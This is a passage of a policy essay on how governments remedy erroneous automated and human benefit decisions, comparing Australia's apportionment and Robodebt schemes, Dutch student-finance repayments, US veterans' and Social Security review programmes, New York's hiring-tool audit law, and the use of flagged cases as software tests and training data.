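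The argument from closure applies more strongly to some people than to others. Reopening a debt that someone repaid in 2004 could cause worry over very little money. People with paused debts had spent years unsure whether they would have to pay, and some told Services Australia that this had affected loans and job opportunities. The Act ended their uncertainty, but often by confirming that they had to pay.

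Validation reaches back to 1991, but payments are available only for debts from September 2003 onwards, a gap that is hard to justify. The government explained that a change in the law in 2003 made apportionment clearly unlawful for most payments. But it had accepted that the practice was inconsistent with the law from 1991, and the Parliamentary Library found no clear reason for excluding the earlier debts. A person who paid too much in 1998 therefore loses the argument that the debt was unlawful and gets nothing from the scheme.

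### People whom prosecutors had charged

Some people faced criminal charges over debts that included apportioned income. The government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions between May 2018 and May 2023 were affected. In November 2023, federal prosecutors told Services Australia that two people convicted in cases involving apportionment were still serving prison sentences. By December, one had left prison, and prosecutors had withdrawn all such cases that were still active.

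People found guilty of fraud over a debt cannot receive a scheme payment for it. Services Australia argues that prosecutors had to prove dishonesty and that an error in the amount doesn't change what the person intended. That is reasonable if the person hid a job altogether. But an error in the amount can affect the sentence, and it may also have made the person's reported income look more dishonest than it was. Anderson pointed out that prosecutors must prove every material fact beyond reasonable doubt. A finding that the person would have owed some money anyway does not meet that standard.

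He criticised the bill for not dealing directly with these convictions. Services Australia says that people can appeal against a conviction or sentence and ask for a recalculation to use in court. They must therefore start the process and find a lawyer themselves, possibly years after serving the sentence. Mass recalculation was rejected because of its cost, but that argument is weak here because the group is small and the consequences are much more serious than a $100 error. The government could recalculate these debts without waiting for an appeal and give the results to each person and to the prosecutors.

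### Robodebt: refunds without recalculation

Australia had already handled another unlawful method differently. Under Robodebt, the government took people's annual income from tax records, averaged it over fortnights, and claimed a debt if the result did not match what they had reported. In November 2019, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised this way was unlawful. In May 2020, it announced refunds.

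In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of the robodebt class action that included $112 million in new compensation. Press reports often give a larger figure, such as the "cumulative $1.2 billion" in SBS News' *Government faces pressure to reveal robodebt scheme payout details*, which also counts refunds and cancelled debts. According to Murphy's judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another $475 million to settle an appeal in the case, after a royal commission had revealed more about what officials knew.

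The government refunded or cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaged tax data, without working out what each person actually owed. Some of these people had probably been overpaid and kept the money. Current benefit recipients did not have to apply for their refunds, though former recipients often had to confirm their bank details.

The government could distinguish Robodebt from apportionment by the evidence behind the debts. An annual income figure shows almost nothing about what a casual worker earned in a particular fortnight, whereas a payslip shows earnings over a short period. In the apportionment sample, most debts remained after recalculation. The government had no comparable reason to think most Robodebt claims were close to the right amount.

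About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the Robodebt class action were ineligible for the settlement because officials had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements or similar evidence. Officials probably used apportionment for many of these debts. Someone who ignored the original letter, and whose debt therefore rested on tax data, could get all their money back, while someone who sent in payslips as asked might get $200 from the new scheme.

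The 2025 Act expressly excludes Robodebt from its validation, but according to the Parliament of Australia digest, it is unclear whether this also excludes payslip-based debts from the same programmes. If it does, the government has left some apportioned debts open to challenge while validating others.

### The Netherlands: repaying students after biased selection

The Dutch government repaid people even though the decisions against them may have been factually correct. Its student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help choose which students to check for fraud. The profile, a set of rules rather than a trained model, gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived near their parents. Investigators could visit a student's address and talk to the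 neighbours. If DUO concluded that the student did not live there, it reclaimed part of the grant and could impose a fine.

The profile did not use ethnicity, but its criteria led DUO to check students with a migration background disproportionately often. Journalists reported the pattern in 2023, and in March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. That November, the government announced that it would set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students, or roughly €6,000 each.

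This error was different from a wrong calculation. A student whom the profile selected might really have been living with her parents, so an auditor could have confirmed that DUO reclaimed the right amount and still found that it had chosen her unfairly. Nobody could say whether DUO would have visited her under a fair system, since it might have picked her at random. The bias changed each student's chance of being checked, and that change does not appear in the file.

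The government treated the evidence from these checks as unlawfully obtained and reversed the resulting decisions. The remedy therefore depends on how DUO selected students, not on whether each student had broken the rules, so some students who cheated presumably got their money back. The alternative was to leave the penalties in place for thousands of students whom the state had singled out unfairly, and to ask each of them for proof that nobody could provide.

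This reasoning would apply equally to a trained model that selected people for checks. It is less helpful for apportionment, because the government could in principle recalculate those debts if it had the payslips. The Dutch case was also far smaller. Repaying 10,000 students is manageable even if some do not deserve the money, but a government dealing with 3 million people may reasonably give more weight to the cost.

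### Choosing a remedy

These cases differ in how people got a remedy and what they received:

| | Apportionment payments | Robodebt refunds | Dutch student repayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The person applies | The government identifies the debts | The government identifies the students |
| Amount | Fixed bands, up to $600 a debt | What the person had paid | What DUO had reclaimed or charged |
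| Original decision | Stands, and is now valid | Reversed | Reversed |
| People who may really have owed money | Included, except those convicted of fraud | Included | Included |

Automatic payment reaches people who do not know about the error or who find official forms difficult. The government forecast that fewer than a third of the people with potentially affected debts would apply for an apportionment payment, although some of the others had only older debts or debts calculated without apportionment. But to pay people automatically, the agency needs to know where to send the money. SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing* describes a separate error in which people had repaid too much. When the article was published, Services Australia had refunded only 338 of them, and about 2,700 had died before it identified the problem.

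An agency can pay some people automatically and ask the rest to apply. Around half of the people with potentially apportioned debts were still receiving benefits, so Services Australia should have had bank details for most of them and could have paid them automatically. It would still have needed to check each debt for apportionment or accept that some payments would go to people it had not affected. Each payment was $200 and a full recalculation takes several hours, so accepting some unnecessary payments may cost less than checking, depending on how quickly staff can tell whether a debt used apportionment.

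With flat sums, the agency doesn't have to work out the correct result for every case. They suit errors that are small and similar in size, but work badly for the few people with large losses. The agency could offer everyone the flat sum and let anyone with good evidence choose an individual calculation instead. For this to be a real choice, it should tell people roughly what the error might have cost them before they give up their right to claim more.

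People also need to learn that the error happened. Services Australia sent text messages and letters to those whose debts it paused, but the Department of Social Services thought that people who had already repaid were probably unaware of the problem. They can see a list of their eligible debts by signing in to the online application, but they have to know to look. A useful notice would go to each person the agency can identify. It would give the date and amount of the debt, explain what was wrong with the method, and state whether the person's result was wrong or only might have been. Services Australia found apportionment hard to explain when it tested letters with customers, which is a reason to keep the legal detail off the first page.

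Finally, the government has to decide what to do about errors in people's favour. The department counted the risk of higher debts as a drawback of recalculation, since 31% of the recalculated debts went up. Parliament could have removed that risk by allowing officials to lower old debts but not raise them. This would have cost the government the roughly $190 million it had undercharged, but it was unlikely to collect most of that anyway. It would also have let people ask for a recalculation without worrying that they might owe more. US Social Security staff already work under a similar restriction when they miss a deadline through lack of diligence.

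## Whether findings without reversal improve later decisions

An overseer that tells Elena she was underpaid but leaves the payment unchanged has to justify the finding mainly by its effect on later claimants. The finding can prevent future errors only if it reaches whoever controls the system, and that person has the power and a reason to change it.

Any of these can be missing. Nobody may realise that the software needs changing, as with the job seekers' penalties in Australia. A benefits office that rents a model may understand a fault but have to wait for the vendor to fix it. The US Social Security Administration had the power to change its finality rule but didn't, despite repeated recommendations.

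Few agencies have tested whether their findings prevent errors. The most careful test concerned decisions by human judges rather than computers.

### Veterans' appeals: a random test of quality review

For years the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed claims for benefits, picked 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions at random for quality review. Staff attorneys read each draft, and if they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum recommending a correction. The Board wanted the programme to measure accuracy and reduce remands, which are cases sent back by the court above it.

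Because the Board chose the drafts at random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in other respects. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) evaluated the programme in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, using the Board's internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded their cases. The estimates were precise, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large effect.

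The judges had not yet issued the opinions, so this did not test flags on settled outcomes. That made success easier in one way, since a judge who accepted a memorandum could still correct the case. But comparing reviewed with unreviewed cases can miss what judges learn. If a judge learnt from one memorandum to avoid a mistake in all her cases, both groups would improve equally and the comparison would show no difference. The Board could have detected such learning by sending memoranda only to a randomly chosen group of judges. The result is therefore strong evidence that review did little for the cases the attorneys read, but weaker evidence that judges learnt nothing from it.

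### What the Board counted as an error

Ho and colleagues concluded from the Board's records that the programme probably failed by design, because meeting the target for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. An attorney who flags a draft may help the veteran, but also lowers the Board's reported accuracy rate. The Board reported 94% for 2018, when its output rose from 52,661 to 85,288 decisions, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. David Ames, who co-wrote the study, called the rate "an essentially arbitrary number" in Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019).

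The Board's definition of error was once too broad. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that the Board was counting faults such as poor formatting, which would never lead the court to reverse or remand a decision (GAO, 2002). Counting these faults made the Board look less accurate than it was.

Two decades later, the Board had the opposite problem. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describes reviewers who, out of respect for judges' discretion, looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable". A majority of the review team and its chief had to agree on an error before anyone told the judge. For appeals under the system introduced in 2019, the Board reported an accuracy rate of 91.9% in fiscal year 2022. Yet the court remanded, at least in part, more than 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed between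 2019 and 2022. About three-quarters of the reasons the Board recorded for these remands concerned inadequate explanations of its findings. Whether an explanation is adequate is usually debatable, so a draft could pass review even if the court was likely to remand the decision.

The two percentages describe different cases, because veterans mostly appeal decisions they think they can overturn. Board officials also argued that the court's standard is subjective and that many remands come from mediation, without a judge examining the case. Even so, a review that largely leaves out the most common reason for remands is unlikely to reduce remands much.

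Most of the benefit also had to come from cases that nobody reviewed. In fiscal year 2022, reviewers flagged 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled under the new system, or 8.1%. The Board issued 23,529 decisions of this kind that year. If reviewers would have flagged the unreviewed ones at the same rate, about 1,760 of those contained errors. Correcting all 144 flagged drafts would therefore have fixed less than a tenth of the decisions with such errors.

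The Board tried to spread the lessons through training and a monthly digest of errors. But GAO found that the Board had not systematically assessed whether these worked, and did not track whether judges corrected the drafts that reviewers flagged. Rulings on issues outside the Board's jurisdiction fell from about 20% of errors in fiscal years 2020 and 2021 to 4% in 2022. Board officials didn't know why. The drop may be due to the feedback or to a change in the cases.

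Since December 2024, judges have had ten days to state whether they will correct an error flagged in a sampled draft, and officials report that most agree to. As of March 2025, GAO was still waiting for a written plan to study the causes of common errors and for examples of the Board assessing its own remedies. The Board also refused to study how consistently its judges decide, citing their independence. An agency that finds an error in its software can order the correction without facing that objection.

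### Social Security: feedback on cases too old to change

The Social Security Administration's Appeals Council reviews decisions by the agency's hearing judges and can send cases back to them. According to the 2021 report for ACUS, the agency had learnt by the early 2000s that its reasons for sending cases back stayed largely the same, and that sending them back had done little to change how judges decided. Even reopening a case and giving the claimant a new decision therefore does not guarantee that anyone learns from it.

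The agency then began using the Council's decisions as data. It classified errors, mapped where they occurred, and gave judges a tool that showed why the Council had returned their cases and how their records compared with other judges'. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* adds that judges from the Council and the hearing offices work together to resolve differences in how they interpret the rules. This matters because a judge who thinks the reviewer has misread the law has little reason to follow the feedback.

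Some of the feedback comes from decisions that the Council will not change. The Council has 60 days to take up a hearing decision on its own initiative, and for these early reviews it can choose cases at random or by issue, but not by who decided them. Later, it can examine a series of decisions by one judge to look for patterns, in what the agency calls a focused review. The agency has told Congress that these late reviews do not change the decisions. Few existing practices come closer to flagging errors in settled decisions in order to improve later ones.

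It is less certain whether the feedback improves decisions. The published accounts rely mainly on descriptions and trends, not on a comparison with judges who got no feedback. Gerald Ray, who co-wrote several of them, was a senior official in the programme. The agency also made other changes at the time. In 2013, for example, it limited each judge to deciding 960 cases a year, which may have improved decisions by giving judges more time for each case.

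Another difficulty is that judges chosen for focused review after a bad year may improve without it. Suppose the Council usually returns 20% of a judge's appealed decisions, but bad luck raises the figure to 30% one year and prompts a review. The next year's figure will probably be closer to 20% even without feedback. The agency could avoid this problem by listing all the judges with high rates, reviewing a random half this year, and comparing the two halves before reviewing the rest next year.

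The veterans' study therefore provides good evidence about a weak programme. Social Security's programme is more promising, but the evidence on it is weak. The veterans' reviewers told judges about an error in one draft, but a judge who sees the same error in 15 of her own decisions has more reason to think her method is at fault.

### New York: published audits with no duty to act

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check some hiring and promotion tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis if they replace or substantially assist human judgment.

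For each sex, race and ethnic group, the auditor divides the share of people the tool selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8, which just meets the regulators' 80% rule of thumb. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that, under the city's guidance, employers need not act on the results.

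Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. If publication led employers to repair their tools, later audits should show better ratios. The researchers found 2024 versions of 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, but could not tell whether the tools had improved. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. The reports also lacked version numbers, so a different ratio might have come from a different tool. Some employers and auditors had replaced the old report with the new one, so only people who had saved the old one could compare them.

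Missing data make the ratios even harder to interpret. Suppose that, in the example above, another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women, and their impact ratio was 0.53. If it selected them all, it selected 90 of 150 women, and the ratio was 1.2. Neither extreme is likely, but the published 0.8 could be far from the true ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. On the worst assumptions, 70% of the ratios they could test this way might really be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% if they assumed that applicants with missing data came from the same mix of groups as the others.

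The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called that enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department.

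The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Such enforcement might produce more and better audits, but the law would still not require an employer to repair a tool that an audit showed to be biased. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research that also found that the city established a procedure but left remedies to other mechanisms.

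After more than three years under the law, there is no clear evidence that publishing the results makes hiring tools fairer. The law may have had some effect, but the published reports are too inconsistent to show it.

### Turning flagged cases into tests

Developers can use a flag on a computer's decision more directly than a judge can use a memorandum. They can keep Elena's case on file, run every new version of the software on it before release, and hold back any version that does not pay her the correct $325. Programmers call this a regression test. It catches old errors that return, such as when someone rewrites the program three years later and copies the wrong limit from an outdated manual.

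One flag can produce several tests. The software reduced Elena's benefit once she earned more than $100, when the limit should have been $150. Developers should check that someone who earns exactly $150 gets the full $400 and that someone who earns $152 gets $399. Each test also needs a date, because if the limit later rises to $160, the software must use $160 for new claims and still apply $150 when it recalculates an old week.

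A test can require a step rather than a final outcome. For the Australian job seekers, the test can require the system to wait for an official's decision before cancelling anything. For Mr D's case, developers could enter a tribunal ruling in his favour, followed by a note that another division had no jurisdiction, and check that his visa stays in force.

Mistaken flags can do more harm in a set of tests than in a report. In the earlier example, about 12 of the 24 flags were mistaken. If developers turned all 24 into tests, a perfect version of the software would fail about half of them, and developers could make it pass only by adding errors. Someone should therefore check each case again before it becomes a test, and developers should be able to challenge the expected result.

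A system can also pass all its old tests and fail on new cases. Developers know the old cases when they write the repair, so passing them shows little about undiscovered faults. Artificial cases can be even less informative. Gerchick and colleagues found New York audits that used randomly generated applicant scores and so could not show how the tool treated real people.

New cases chosen at random are a better check than old flagged ones. If reviewers examine 300 such cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the system's true error rate is below about 1%, assuming they missed nothing. Passing 300 old flagged cases doesn't support that estimate, because they aren't a random sample of the current caseload.

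### Flagged cases as training data

Adding corrected cases to a model's training data has a less predictable effect than changing a rule. Correcting the earnings limit fixes everyone's payment at once, but adding one corrected case may not change the model's answer even for the person whose case it was.

The set of corrected cases also depends on which decisions the auditors examined. Suppose auditors re-examine 1,000 refusals, find that 100 were wrong and send only those 100 to the developers. Every new example then trains the model to approve someone it used to refuse, and it may start approving people it rightly refused before. The developers also need the 900 confirmed refusals and a sample of approvals audited in the same way.

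Retraining can make a model get cases wrong that it previously got right. Suppose the old model makes 60 errors in 1,000 test cases. The new one corrects 30 of these but makes 20 new errors. Its error rate falls from 6% to 5%, yet 20 people who would have received the right answer now receive a wrong one. Developers who look only at the overall rate will miss these new errors, so they should compare the two versions case by case. They should also keep the test cases out of the training data, because otherwise the model may have memorised the answers.

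These are ordinary engineering practices, and they very likely help with coded rules, where a test can reliably catch a known fault. There is much less public evidence on whether agencies use them well or how many errors they prevent in benefit or visa systems.

### Who pays for the errors

An agency may understand a finding and be able to act on it, but not want to. Elena's agency saves $100,000 every week that its underpayment of 4,000 people goes unnoticed. If nobody can make it repay them, it saves more money the later it discovers the error. This is the main incentive argument against leaving past outcomes alone, and the Social Security Administration's failure to change its finality rule fits it in part. The Administration was mostly overpaying the people concerned, so it cannot have been trying to save money, but no one made it bear the cost of delay.

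Yet agencies that have to redo faulty decisions don't always prevent the errors. The veterans' board had to decide remanded cases again, and these made up almost 14% of its workload in fiscal year 2022, but GAO found that the board had not analysed the underlying causes of the remands. At Social Security, years of returned cases had done little to change judges' behaviour. Heavy caseloads pushed judges in both places to decide quickly, and that pressure was probably more immediate than the prospect of a case coming back a year or two later.

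Correcting individual cases may even weaken the pressure to repair the system. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in a 1974 report for ACUS that an agency that reviews every decision and corrects each error it finds has less need to ask why the errors keep occurring. The argument is weaker for automated decisions, because an agency that finds 4,000 identical errors will almost certainly notice that they have the same cause.

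Defenders of flagging reply that the threat of mass reversal makes agencies avoid looking for errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme offers some evidence. In August 2018, a law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the law did not support debts based on averaged income. The department never asked for a final version, and the government kept raising such debts until November 2019. Accepting the advice could have meant refunding hundreds of millions of dollars. But officials also had political reasons to protect the scheme, so it is hard to know whether they would have acted sooner if promised that old debts would stand.

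Employers in New York have similar mixed incentives. In December 2025, the state amended its human rights law to state that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could therefore help a rejected applicant sue. This gives employers a reason to repair a biased tool, but also a reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them. They already had wide latitude to decide this. Before the amendment, Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% used applicant-tracking software. Not all such software falls under the city's law, so the gap does not prove that companies were avoiding it.

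Reviewers may not search honestly for errors even when their findings cannot reverse settled decisions. The veterans' reviewers read drafts, so their findings threatened no settled decision, but they still looked only for undebatable errors. The Board had a reason to prefer this narrow definition of error, because it had a public accuracy rate to maintain.

A government can make an agency pay for errors without changing anyone's outcome. From October 2027, US states with high error rates in food assistance will have to pay, whether or not they correct the sampled households' payments. That gives states a financial reason to prevent errors, but also to undercount them, and state auditors make the first count.

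The government could also charge an agency less for errors it finds and reports itself than for errors that outsiders discover. This would reward agencies for looking for errors. The discount would cost claimants nothing if it reduced a penalty paid to the treasury, but if it limited back payments, people like Elena would bear the cost.
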